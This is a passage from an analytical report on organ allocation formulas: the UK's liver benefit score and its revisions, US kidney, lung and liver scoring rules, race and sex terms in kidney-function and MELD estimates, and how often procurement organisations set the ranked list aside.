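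Evidence about waiting times is weaker. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. In *NLOS*, its response to the draft official review, the charity says that these patients commonly report longer waits and that the review linked this to the weight on age. But in the first-year data, half of the patients with the disease got a liver, slightly more than the 47% for the whole list. These figures don't show how long the other half went on to wait.

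### The cancer anomaly and the 2022 revision

Critics writing in *The Lancet* in 2023 showed a second fault, which was harder to find. The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues trace this to the use of separate models for the two groups. The patients whose data were used to build the cancer model were older than the others, with a median age of 58 against 53, but their livers worked better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up as the liver fails, was 21 against 57. Moving a patient from one model to the other could therefore produce a clinically implausible result.

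Nobody could have seen this from the list of inputs, and it was hard to see in the model's coefficients, which the methods paper warns against interpreting one at a time where factors interact. To find it, someone had to run a patient's data through both models and compare the results, which a surgeon with 45 minutes to respond to an offer was unlikely to do.

The agency's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which writes the allocation policy, agreed to set up a working unit. The unit ran 14 simulations of the scheme's first year, each using a different version of the models and giving every liver to the patient ranked first. Four of the simulations appear below. "Patient-years" are the unit's estimate of total survival, before and after transplant, for all 1,194 patients.

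| Version of the score | Deaths or removals from the list | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| New waiting-list data, earliest year as baseline | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| New waiting-list data, latest year as baseline | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Version the unit recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The two middle rows differ only in which past year the designers assigned to new patients. The model includes the year a patient joined the list because survival varied from year to year, so new patients had to be given a past year. Choosing the latest year instead of the earliest made cancer patients more than seven times as likely to be first in line. Few people would have recognised that choice as a decision about whether cancer patients get livers.

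Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, and the unit rejected versions that ranked them first for less than 10% or more than 21% of livers. This standard of proportional access does not appear in the formula. The unit also wanted survival curves that doctors found plausible, and because there was little data beyond two years, it built the waiting-list curves from published research. The version it recommended had nearly the same number of deaths as the original and tripled the cancer patients' share of first places, but it lost 200 patient-years, or about 5%, so a group that cared only about total survival would have chosen a different version.

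The correction for cancer patients made the age problem worse. In the simulation of the recommended version, 63% of patients in their sixties got a liver, compared with 55% in reality. Among patients aged 17 to 39, the share fell from 44% to 38%. The working unit acknowledged that more livers would go to older patients, and attributed this to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older. The agency updated the score in October 2022.

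The agency made another adjustment within eight months. The working unit had agreed that the revised models should include only statistically significant factors, and being in hospital was one of them for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that the agency set this factor's effect to zero in May 2023, after discussions in two committees. The policy still lists inpatient status among patient characteristics, so a reader of that list would think it counted.

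Decisions made after the score ranks patients may also affect who receives a liver. In simulations, the original score ranked a cancer patient first for 5% of livers, but cancer patients received 12% of the actual transplants that year. In practice, unlike in the simulations, transplant teams decline offers, and the livers then move down the list or go to centres that can choose among their own patients. This may explain part of the difference, though nobody has shown that doctors were deliberately compensating for the score.

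### The case for the score

Fewer people have died waiting since the scheme began. In the three years before it, 10% to 11% of adults who joined the list for a planned transplant died or became too ill for one within a year. The figure was 6% and then 8% in the scheme's first two years, rose to 12% in the first year of the pandemic, and has been 8% or 9% since. Overall, it fell from 10.9% before the scheme to 8.6% under it. At the earlier rate, about 148 more of the 6,238 people who joined the list under the scheme would have died or become too ill within a year.

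An increase in transplants doesn't explain the more recent figures. In the last of those earlier years, 71% of patients who joined the list had a transplant within a year, compared with 61% in 2023/24. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly, so the scheme doesn't seem to have reduced deaths on the list by giving livers to patients who then died after surgery. The seven patient organisations criticise the score on several grounds but accept that it has led to fewer deaths on the list.

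The designers had also tested their choice before the launch by simulating three rankings of patients whose records the models had not used. They ranked patients only by need, only by survival after the transplant, and by the difference between the two, which is the benefit score. The benefit score did best when deaths and years of life were considered together.

The before-and-after comparison can't show that the formula saved these lives, because national sharing began on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the score measures need better than its predecessor, that national sharing helped very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers, or both. If most of the gain came from national sharing, a different score might have saved as many people and been better for younger patients.

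Defenders of the score also answered the cancer criticism in letters to *The Lancet*. A reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the letters. Raj and colleagues replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, low priority could be medically right for some of them, but this doesn't explain why cancer should add to predicted survival when everything else is equal. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the American urgency score that the critics preferred, also has difficulties with cancer patients.

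The same commenter makes the broader point that the old British rule was also a statistical formula. Centres used UKELD to judge how ill their patients were, so the reform replaced a simple formula with a more complicated one. Narayanan and colleagues agree about the history, and don't think using a formula makes the new system illegitimate. Thousands of people need organs, decisions have to be quick, and in their view an explicit rule at least gives the public something to argue about. They worry that relying on calculation gives too much weight to whatever is easy to count. Trivedi's patients thought it unfair that people born with liver disease should wait behind people whose drinking had damaged their livers, but no committee wants to decide how much drinking should count against a patient.

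The two rules differed mainly in who could depart from their arithmetic. Before 2018, a doctor who thought UKELD misjudged one of her patients could argue the case with colleagues in her own centre, and they could give that patient the next suitable liver. They could do nothing for patients at other centres, so a very ill person elsewhere might lose out.

### What a doctor could do about a low score

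The 30-year-old's doctor may believe that her patient should come before the 60-year-old, but the *Financial Times* reported that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal against it. The allocation policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases that the guidelines do not cover, but a young patient with a low score is an ordinary result of the guidelines.

Declining the liver for the 60-year-old wouldn't help either, even if he attends the same centre, because the liver would go to the next person on the national list. The doctor can make sure her patient's blood results are up to date, since the agency recalculates scores from the data that centres send in. That corrects a factual error but doesn't change the five-year limit.

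The rules give surgeons more freedom with super-urgent patients. A surgeon who wants a liver for someone lower on the super-urgent list may contact the surgeons of higher-ranked patients to seek an agreement. The policy has no similar procedure for patients ranked by the benefit score.

Doctors have the best chance to choose the patient when a liver is donated after circulatory death. The local centre receives these offers first and may accept for any patient on its list. According to the policy, most centres choose the patient in greatest need but also consider the patient's age, size and type of disease, and the condition of the liver. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years (1,699 of 6,623). Centres have a similar choice when several patients' teams have turned down a liver and the agency offers it to every centre at once.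 If more than one centre accepts, the order on the list usually determines which of them gets it.

PSC Support describes this discretion as "a lifeline" because it lets doctors make up for some of the disadvantage that the national score creates. But according to the policy, the risk of graft failure is about twice as high for livers donated after circulatory death, so a young patient whose doctor chooses her despite a low score may get a riskier liver than a patient chosen by the score would. Her chances also depend on which centre she attends and who else is waiting there.

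For about 15 weeks in 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the agency gave centres back much of their old choice by telling them to consider each named offer for any of their patients. It returned to strict named offers on 9 July. Only the agency could give surgeons that choice, and it could also take it away.

### The 2025 review

The agency began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. The seven patient organisations asked it to reconsider the weight on age, to look beyond five years now that more data exist, and to count quality of life. One patient they quoted, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The agency presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025, and PSC Support's response describes the main ones:

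- Age should not enter the new score as an unadjusted variable.
- The score should be based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical detail than UKELD provides.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority, and the agency should introduce it immediately.
- The design should be simpler, with a tool that lets people calculate scores for themselves.

The first two might not help the 30-year-old in the example. If the agency removed age from the inputs but kept the five-year subtraction, her other test results might still predict that she would survive longer without a transplant, and the 60-year-old would stay ahead. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs. A pure measure of need would also put the 60-year-old first, since he is more likely to die this year. The 30-year-old would gain only if the new score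 gave enough weight to quality of life, or if her diagnosis qualified for some of the extra points that the draft proposes for certain conditions.

The appeal and the calculator would change what patients and doctors can do in an individual case. PSC Support argues that the appeal depends on the calculator, because people can't challenge a score they can't see or understand. Meredith had to rely on an unofficial calculator, and even when she understood her score, she had nowhere to take her complaint.

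The charity British Liver Trust said during the review that the review's recommendations would go to the agency's medical director and senior managers. The medical director, Manas (2025), announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* around the end of 2025 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The role gave Rowe, a liver specialist from Leeds and one of the score's best-informed critics, a large say in what replaces it. He sat on the working unit that revised the score in 2021 and co-wrote both the *Lancet* critique of the cancer anomaly and the 2024 study of age.

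Even after a new rule is agreed, the ranking may not change soon. According to the charity PSC Support, the draft review found that the agency had still not made some changes to the scheme that its advisers had agreed more than five years earlier. The charity called for better computer systems. Software has also changed the ranking unintentionally. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected which liver patients appeared on the match run, and the agency took eight days to remove it.

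The agency can act quickly once it has decided. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the agency announced much higher priority for children on adult donor hearts, starting the following week. Doctors and families had objected that children were waiting five times as long as adults. PSC Support wants centres to keep their discretion over livers donated after circulatory death until the new score is running and has been shown not to disadvantage anyone unfairly.

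## Rule-making records: kidney, lung and liver scores in the United States

OPTN, the network that writes American organ allocation rules, publishes its proposals and invites comments, and then its board votes on the result. Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the board's seats. If rule-level control can keep value judgments with humans, it should do so here, and the records are detailed enough to check whether it does.

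### Kidneys: years of life against an equal chance

By the early 2000s, most American kidneys went to whoever had waited longest, although nobody had planned this. The original rules favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains that better anti-rejection drugs made close matching less important, so OPTN gradually reduced its weight and waiting time became the main criterion. Kidneys that might have worked for decades often went to people with few years to live, while young patients needed another transplant because the kidneys they received soon failed.

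OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003. A year later it asked for a study of ranking patients by life years from transplant (LYFT), their predicted lifetime with a transplant minus their predicted lifetime without one. The UK's liver score uses the same calculation but counts only the first five years. Without that limit, the effect of age reverses and young patients gain the most. A separate body that analyses transplant data simulated the proposal and found that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

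David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern algorithms, recounts the debate in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022) and outlined it in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published under the same title. In February 2007, several hundred surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss LYFT. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, told them that he had delayed his need for a transplant by looking after himself for decades. Under LYFT, he would lose priority because of that delay, and his daughters, who had inherited the disease, would face the same penalty.

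In a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson said that OPTN abandoned the purely benefit-based ranking after this meeting. OPTN's own timeline shows that LYFT was discussed for nearly two more years, including in a consultation in September 2008 and a public forum in January 2009. OPTN said it dropped LYFT because of its complexity. A patient's priority could change sharply from one kidney to the next, and hospitals feared they couldn't keep everyone on their lists ready for surgery. Robinson later told the panel that objections like Grawe's were part of the reason, which fits the documents better. Whatever the reason, the simulation let a layman see how the formula would affect people his age and object before anyone used it.

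The kidney committee ran more than 50 simulations. Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, a presentation by the committee's chair, compared the main options:

| Option | Extra years of life, per year of transplants | Share of kidneys to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
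| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The committee chose the option with the smallest gain in years of life. Compared with LYFT, it gave up about 17,400 years of life annually, or two-thirds of the possible improvement, and kept far more transplants for older people. The committee had these figures when it made the decision, which someone who cares only about total survival would call a bad one. With the old lung rules, analysts had to work out the implied weights afterwards.

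The law also limited the committee's options. Age matching would have given priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but in 2011 the committee heard that this might breach the federal Age Discrimination Act. Friedewald told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected, "so we dropped it" (*Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*).

### What the 2014 compromise did with age

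Under the kidney allocation system that took effect on 4 December 2014, the 20% of adults with the longest predicted survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys with the best predicted quality. Some groups come ahead of them, including children and patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors. For most other kidneys, waiting time remains the main factor.

A direct rule about age looked legally risky, but the survival prediction still depends heavily on the patient's age, along with years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. By Friedewald's figures, 97% of waiting patients aged 18 to 25 fall in the favoured fifth, compared with 44% of those aged 36 to 45 and none over 55.

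The formula also sets how much each patient trait counts relative to the others, which few people would think to debate. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American allocation scores, lists the coefficients. A higher total means shorter predicted survival, and each year of age above 25 adds 0.047 for someone without diabetes. For a 25-year-old who has not started dialysis, diabetes adds 0.914, about the same as 19 extra years of age.

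*Fixing a Mismatch*, which argues for bringing age into kidney allocation more directly, describes two patients who get the same result. One is 27, has diabetes and has spent eight years on dialysis after two failed transplants. The other is 64 and has not yet needed dialysis. Their totals are:

- **The 27-year-old:** 0.06 for age, 0.16 for previous transplants, 0.47 for dialysis and 1.26 for diabetes, which makes about 1.96.
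- **The 64-year-old:** 1.83 for age and 0.13 for not having started dialysis, which also makes about 1.96.

Neither is in the favoured fifth. The prediction may be accurate for both, but it estimates how long they would live after a transplant, not how much they would gain from one.

Public comment changed the proposal less than the length of the process suggests. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) counted 225 responses, 121 of them in support. Sixteen comments questioned the survival prediction, including its accuracy and its use of age, but the committee kept it unchanged. The committee accepted some practical requests, such as limiting a special consent requirement to the riskiest kidneys.

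The committee also kept a disputed change to how waiting time was counted. Under the old rules, a patient on dialysis earned no waiting time until a hospital registered her, which favored people with good access to specialists. The new rules counted from the first day of dialysis. Eight responses opposed this and another proposed a cap, but the committee found that a cap would disproportionately harm minority patients. Robinson reports that after 2014 the gap in transplant rates between racial groups on the waiting list narrowed considerably.

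The open process dealt carefully with the question people were asking but gave geography almost no attention. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found hardly any discussion of the zones within which hospitals first shared organs, although a patient's zone affected her chances more than any other factor that was supposed to be irrelevant. In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a New York patient who needed a lung, sued because a nearby donor's lungs could go to someone farther away in New Jersey. Within days, the lawsuit forced OPTN to replace the lung zones with circles around each donor hospital. OPTN later did the same for livers and kidneys.

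### The race term in the kidney-function estimate

Another value-laden number, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), came from outside the allocation formula. It measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood, and adults who aren't on dialysis start earning waiting time when it falls to 20 or below. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999, a widely used equation raised the result for Black patients, based on small studies and a mistaken theory about racial differences in creatinine.

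Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, measured the effect of a similar race term in a later equation, using data on 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. In a subgroup whose kidney function researchers had also measured directly, the average estimate was 34.9 with the term and 30.1 without it, an increase of about 16%. At that rate, a Black patient whose result without the term was 19, low enough to start accruing waiting time for a transplant, got 22 with it. Her unadjusted result had to fall to about 17 before she qualified.

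Across the whole group, the median time from joining the study to an estimate below 20 was 13.9 years with the term and 12.0 years without it. Without the term, the equation's estimates were slightly low on average. But among patients whose true rate was between 20 and 25, close to the threshold, the average error was 5.1 points with the term and 1.3 without it.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) banned race-adjusted estimates of kidney function for its purposes from 27 July 2022. It found no large change over the next six months in how many Black patients joined the kidney list or received transplants. New patients would qualify on time, but those already waiting still had the later waiting-time start dates that the race-adjusted equation had given them.

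Giving that time back required another rule. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff 2022), a briefing to OPTN's board, reports that the committees first proposed letting hospitals apply for corrections voluntarily, because they expected large programmes to resist a mandate. Public comment overwhelmingly favoured a mandate, and this changed the substance of the rule. From January 2023, every kidney programme had a year to search its waiting list and submit corrections for all eligible Black patients.

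A study by Khazanchi and colleagues, summarised by HealthDay (2026), found that programmes had secured waiting-time corrections for 21,119 patients by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then slowly declined. The rate among other patients didn't change significantly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the patients with corrected times received a kidney during the study. Some of them would have received one anyway, so that figure doesn't show how many transplants the correction caused.

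Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some never qualified, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others probably missed out because nobody could find an old laboratory result. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 patients at one hospital were eligible for a correction and 109 received one. Another 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died. A national committee could entitle these patients to their lost years of waiting time, but getting that time back depended on someone searching the files.

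### Lungs: published weights and a quick correction

From 2005, the lung allocation score combined urgency with survival after transplant. It used the number of days a patient could expect to live over the next year, with and without new lungs:

Raw score = days with a transplant − 2 × days without one

Suppose one patient can expect to live 60 days without a transplant and 240 with it, and another can expect 150 and 345. The second gains more, 195 days against 180, but the first ranks higher, with a raw score of 120 against 45. This is because the score subtracts twice the days expected without a transplant from the days expected with it. The factor of two gives urgency extra weight, which was a choice about values, although the zones limited its effect because they came first in the ranking.

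In March 2023 OPTN replaced the zones and the old score with a single total out of 100, the composite allocation score. The table shows the published weights and an invented adult patient's total. For each goal, the patient receives a rating between 0 and 1, which the computer multiplies by that goal's maximum points.

| Goal | Maximum points | Patient's rating | Patient's points |
|---|---|---|---|
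| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Biological barriers: blood type, antibodies and height (5 each) | 15 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Access: under 18 (20), past living donor (5) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency: travel and distance | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **42** |

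Anyone can now use simple arithmetic to test the rule's value judgments and decide whether to reject them. If this patient became as urgent as the scale allows, she would gain 15 points, for a total of 57. A 17-year-old with her original ratings would have 62, because being under 18 is worth 20 points. The rule therefore puts a moderately urgent teenager ahead of an adult in the greatest danger when everything else is equal. Placement efficiency has a weight of 10%, close to what the transplant community asked for in OPTN's 2020 survey.

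The weights are still easy to misread, because a goal affects the order only as far as patients' ratings differ. Urgency and survival after transplant each have 25 points. If most patients' survival ratings fell between 0.70 and 0.85, that goal would separate them by less than four points, while urgency ratings between 0.05 and 0.90 would separate them by up to about 21. Urgency would then have much more influence on who gets the lungs, despite the equal weights.

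Early results were good. *Final Evaluation Framework and Methodology* (2025), a report for the US health department by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, summarises OPTN's monitoring. Deaths on the waiting list fell, transplant rates rose and lungs travelled farther. The most urgent patients had the shortest waits, as intended. MITRE notes that the monitoring was mainly descriptive and didn't adjust for other changes over the same period, so the new score may not explain all of the improvement.

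Monitoring also showed that the composite score gave too few points to lung patients with blood type O. These patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules had protected type O patients by offering lungs first to people whose blood type was identical to the donor's. After the composite score replaced that protection with points, transplant rates for type O patients fell. OPTN raised their points in September 2023, about six months after the launch. Putting every goal on one scale makes a correction like this easier, because the committee can change one number without rebuilding a sequence of categories.

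### Livers: a blood test that understated women's illness

MELD, the American urgency score for liver patients, uses blood tests to predict death on the waiting list. One test measures creatinine, a marker of kidney function, because failing kidneys make liver disease more dangerous. Women on average have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. A woman with the same result as a man is therefore likely to have worse kidney function.

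The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report in *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* that women were much more likely than men to die while waiting for a liver. They name creatinine as the likely cause of this difference. Body size adds to the problem, since a small patient can't use a large liver.

The original formula multiplied the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57. If a woman with a creatinine level of 1.0 and a man with a level of 1.3 had equally damaged kidneys and the same other results, the man would get 2.5 more points.

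In July 2023, OPTN adopted MELD 3.0, which gives women an extra 1.33 points. It also adds albumin, a blood protein that falls in severe liver disease, and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. The new formula would reduce the man's lead in this example to about 1.6 points if both patients had normal albumin, and to about 1.1 if both had a level of 2.5. So the revision helps women, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage in a case like this one or address the size of available livers.

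Within a year, OPTN banned a race term from one estimate and added a sex term to another. The two decisions are consistent if a term is judged by whether it makes the measurement more accurate for the people it affects. The race term made Black patients near the threshold look healthier than they were, while the sex term partly corrects an error that made women look healthier than they were. A general rule against using personal characteristics in scores would have prevented the correction for women.

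### Did doctors notice first?

In each of these cases, changing the rule fixed the problem, but a clinician might have noticed it earlier or compensated for it without reporting it.

The race term offers the best evidence that some did. OPTN's *Reassess Inclusion of Race in Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Equation* confirms that national policy did not specify whether to use it, so each programme could choose. Some programmes never used the adjustment, but the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) warned them that their patients might still have race-adjusted results from before their referral. A transplant doctor who rejected the adjustment could help the patients who reached her, but not those whose family doctors had seen a reassuring number and never referred them.

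Some of the 2014 national kidney reforms also began as local practices that OPTN had approved. Certain regions had counted waiting time from the first day of dialysis, and some had given kidneys from donors with particular subtypes of blood group A to patients with blood group B. These experiments show that local knowledge can improve a national rule. But because they were approved variations in the rules, they are evidence for local control over rules, not evidence that individual sign-offs were correcting the list.

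Doctors' discretion may have made matters worse for women with liver disease. Doctors can request extra MELD points for patients whose risk the formula misses. According to the National Academies, men were more likely to receive the extra points for liver cancer because more men have the disease. Any efforts by doctors to help individual women didn't close the gap in deaths between women and men.

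Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) notes that wealthy people could get around the geographic zones by joining waiting lists in several areas and travelling for surgery. This did not change the zones for everyone else.

These examples suggest that doctors using bedside discretion sometimes detected a problem and occasionally reduced it, but unevenly. The evidence is biased, because committees write the rule-making records and have little reason to document a surgeon's early suspicions. Still, doctors would probably miss such flaws, because a surgeon may see a few women die waiting for a liver each year, too few to reveal that creatinine is misranking women nationwide. The fall in transplants for type O lung patients likewise became clear when analysts compared groups across the country.

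### The price of open rule-making

The kidney reform took 11 years from the board's first instruction to the launch. If the committee's forecast of 8,380 extra years of life annually was right, each year of delay lost about that many. Some of that time improved the decision, since the simulations and public meetings revealed the effects on older patients. But it also prolonged the use of a system that almost everyone involved thought was wasting kidneys.

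Robinson told the panel that accepting an open invitation still means giving up time and traveling to meetings, which is hardest for those with the fewest resources, and that the transplant system did little to help them. He credits much of what went well to graphs, plain-language summaries and annual reports that let people without technical training follow the argument, all of which need funding.

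Procedural requirements can weaken a rule as well as delay it. When the committees designed the waiting-time corrections, some members wanted every hospital to submit a full list of eligible and ineligible Black patients. That would have required another round of public comment, so the committees settled for a signed statement that the hospital had completed its review. Two and a half years later, Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, asked the board to require written search procedures and to make hospitals tell patients the outcome.

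OPTN decided in 2018 to move every organ to a composite score. When MITRE reported in September 2025, only lungs had one, and proposals for kidneys, livers, hearts, pancreases and intestines were still in development. OPTN had paused all new work on these proposals that July to deal first with procurement organisations that were placing organs out of sequence.

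## Transplant data: how often the ranked list is set aside, and why

American procurement organisations skipped waiting patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The US Congress's audit office put the total at 41,119 transplants (GAO, 2026), so roughly 7,800 organs reached their recipients out of order. Frequent overrides do not by themselves prove that humans are in ethical control.

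People set a transplant ranking aside in three main ways. A surgeon may decline an organ based on what she thinks is good for her patient. A procurement organisation may skip patients on the list to make a transplant quicker or more certain. A review board of other doctors may grant an exception if it decides that the rules gave a patient the wrong priority.

### Declined offers

Decline rates are easy to get wrong because the records count offers and organs separately. In the first 90 months of the UK's national liver scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant made 28,659 offers of livers from brain-dead donors. Of these, 9,915 (35%) were for a named patient on the benefit-score list or the smaller list for variant syndromes. The rest were made by other routes, such as offers to every centre at once.

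| What is counted | Total | Ended in a transplant for a named patient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to named patients, both lists | 9,915 | 2,639 | 27% |
| Livers offered on the benefit-score list | 3,999 | 2,389 | 60% |
| Livers offered on the variant-syndrome list | 418 | 209 | 50% |

Dividing 2,389 by 9,915 would mix livers with offers, and a single liver can generate as many as 18 named offers. (The transplants in the first row slightly exceed the other two combined, because the offer count includes some livers that surgeons had split between two patients.)

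Surgeons declined 54% of the named offers. In another 20% they accepted, but the transplant didn't go ahead. Bad livers can't explain all the refusals, since 3,182 of the 5,325 declined offers involved a liver that surgeons later transplanted. A liver that is too large or too fatty for one patient may suit another, but centres also seem to differ in what they will accept. In the year to September 2025, counting only livers that somebody eventually received, Edinburgh declined 57% of its 94 offers for patients with chronic liver disease and the Royal Free in London declined 22% of its 55. These numbers are small, and the two centres' patients may have differed. Most patients who had any named offers had only one or two, but one had 34.

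The agency also publishes the reasons livers went unused. In 2023/24, 127 livers retrieved from brain-dead donors were not transplanted, most often because of fat in the liver (42) or unusual anatomy (20). The categories cover the donor, the organ, the recipient's fitness and logistics. There is no category for a surgeon's belief that someone else should have come first, although "other" could include a few such cases.

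American kidney refusals are even less likely to involve a comparison between patients. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) reports that 69% of refusals in 2022 and 2023 came from centres declining for several patients at once. A surgeon who declines a kidney for 20 patients at once has judged the kidney, or how much risk her centre will accept, and has hardly considered whether any of the 20 deserves it more than a patient elsewhere. The recorded reasons don't clarify much, since "organ size", for example, may mean that the kidney is poor or that it doesn't fit one particular patient.

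Centres also have reasons to decline that have little to do with the patient. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, explain that a national registry rates every centre twice a year on deaths among waiting patients, transplant rate and one-year organ survival. A successful operation improves a centre's figures slightly, while a failure can damage them badly, and the centre may lose insurance contracts. The ratings adjust for risk, but perhaps not enough to remove the temptation to wait for a safer organ. Small heart centres have an acceptance rate nearly 50% higher than large ones, which receive far more offers. A surgeon could enter the same refusal code whether she turned down an organ for the patient's sake or to protect her centre's rating.

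### How procurement organisations skip patients

To skip patients, a procurement organisation stops following the match run and makes an "open offer" to a centre it expects to accept the organ. That centre may give the organ to any of its patients. The organisation enters a bypass code for the patients it skipped.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), reprinting a *New York Times* investigation, described a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below the patient who should have had the next offer. In *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an interview about her research on skipping, Yu (2026) pointed out that bypassed centres may never learn that a kidney was available. Their patients are then unlikely to find out either.

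An open offer lets the receiving surgeon choose among all her patients, which she normally can't do under the match run. She could use that choice to help a patient she thinks the score undervalues. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* describes a medical reason for choosing a lower-ranked patient, which is that this patient needs a kidney now while those ranked higher would do better to wait for a better one. But the surgeon has this choice only if the procurement organisation calls her centre, and surgeons at the bypassed centres lose even their veto.

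Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 328 kidneys transplanted this way in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. The true figures may be higher. The researchers used the official bypass codes and also searched for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive" in comments under the code for "other" reasons. They found more than a million skipped offers in those comments, about 7% of all those they identified.

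Some overrides couldn't be identified at all because, in one kind of open offer, centres have to enter ordinary refusal codes for the patients above the one they choose. The record then looks as though surgeons declined the kidney for each of those patients. Counting overrides from these codes would attribute some of the procurement organisation's decisions to surgeons.

### Does skipping save organs?

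Defenders of skipping usually argue that it saves organs. A kidney deteriorates in cold storage while staff contact one reluctant centre after another, and a transplant for someone lower on the list is better than no transplant. *Fixing a Mismatch* calls skipping essential when procurement organisations use it properly. Ashlagi and Roth also think some organs need a faster route, but they want it to be transparent.

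Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing the two kidneys of the same donor, which share the donor's age, medical history and cause of death. Their study covered 8,544 donors from 2020 to 2024 who each had at least one kidney transplanted out of order. For 4,313 of these donors (50.5%), a procurement organisation had placed the other kidney in the normal order. These donors supplied only 38% of all kidneys transplanted out of order, because many of the other donors had both kidneys transplanted that way.

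Within the pairs, the kidney that followed the normal order typically went to the patient in ninth place. For the other kidney, the organisations typically began skipping patients at position 393 in 2020 and at position 28 in 2024. Across all kidneys for which they skipped patients, the median position where skipping began fell from 466 to 29.

In 2024, only 15% of the second kidneys went to the centre that had just accepted the first, though an organisation worried about wasting the second might be expected to call that centre. Across all five years, the skipped kidneys travelled further than their partners and spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the second kidney is accepted later and a centre that has taken one risky kidney may not want another. Still, most of these cases do not look like emergency efforts to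 place organs that no nearby centre would take.

The comparison doesn't rule out every difference in quality, because the national data don't record injuries or anatomical problems that affect only one kidney. In these pairs, 58% of the skipped kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and are often harder to transplant.

By position 28, a median of ten centres had received offers, so starting to skip there is also less hasty than it sounds. Ashlagi and Roth cite research by Guan and colleagues showing that early refusals are a useful warning that a kidney may go unused. In that research, about 28% of all kidneys went unused, compared with 88% of those that five centres had each declined for several patients before surgeons recovered them. An organisation that starts skipping after ten centres may therefore be responding to a real risk.

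But Yu and colleagues found that when skipping began before position 100, centres that refused the kidney had cited problems with the donor or organ less often than when skipping began later. They had more often cited problems with the intended recipient, such as antibodies against the donor. Refusals based on the recipient are weaker evidence that nobody else would want the kidney.

Patients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. This is reassuring for the people who received kidneys allocated out of list order, but it doesn't show whether those kidneys would otherwise have gone unused.

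The national trend counts against the defence, though not decisively. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, an explanation from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, notes that more organs went unused as skipping increased. Both increases could have the same cause, since procurement organisations were also recovering more poor-quality kidneys, which are harder to place however they are offered.

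### Who received the skipped kidneys

The paired study also compared the people who received each donor's two kidneys.

| Recipients | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed by skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Median time on dialysis, if they had started | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
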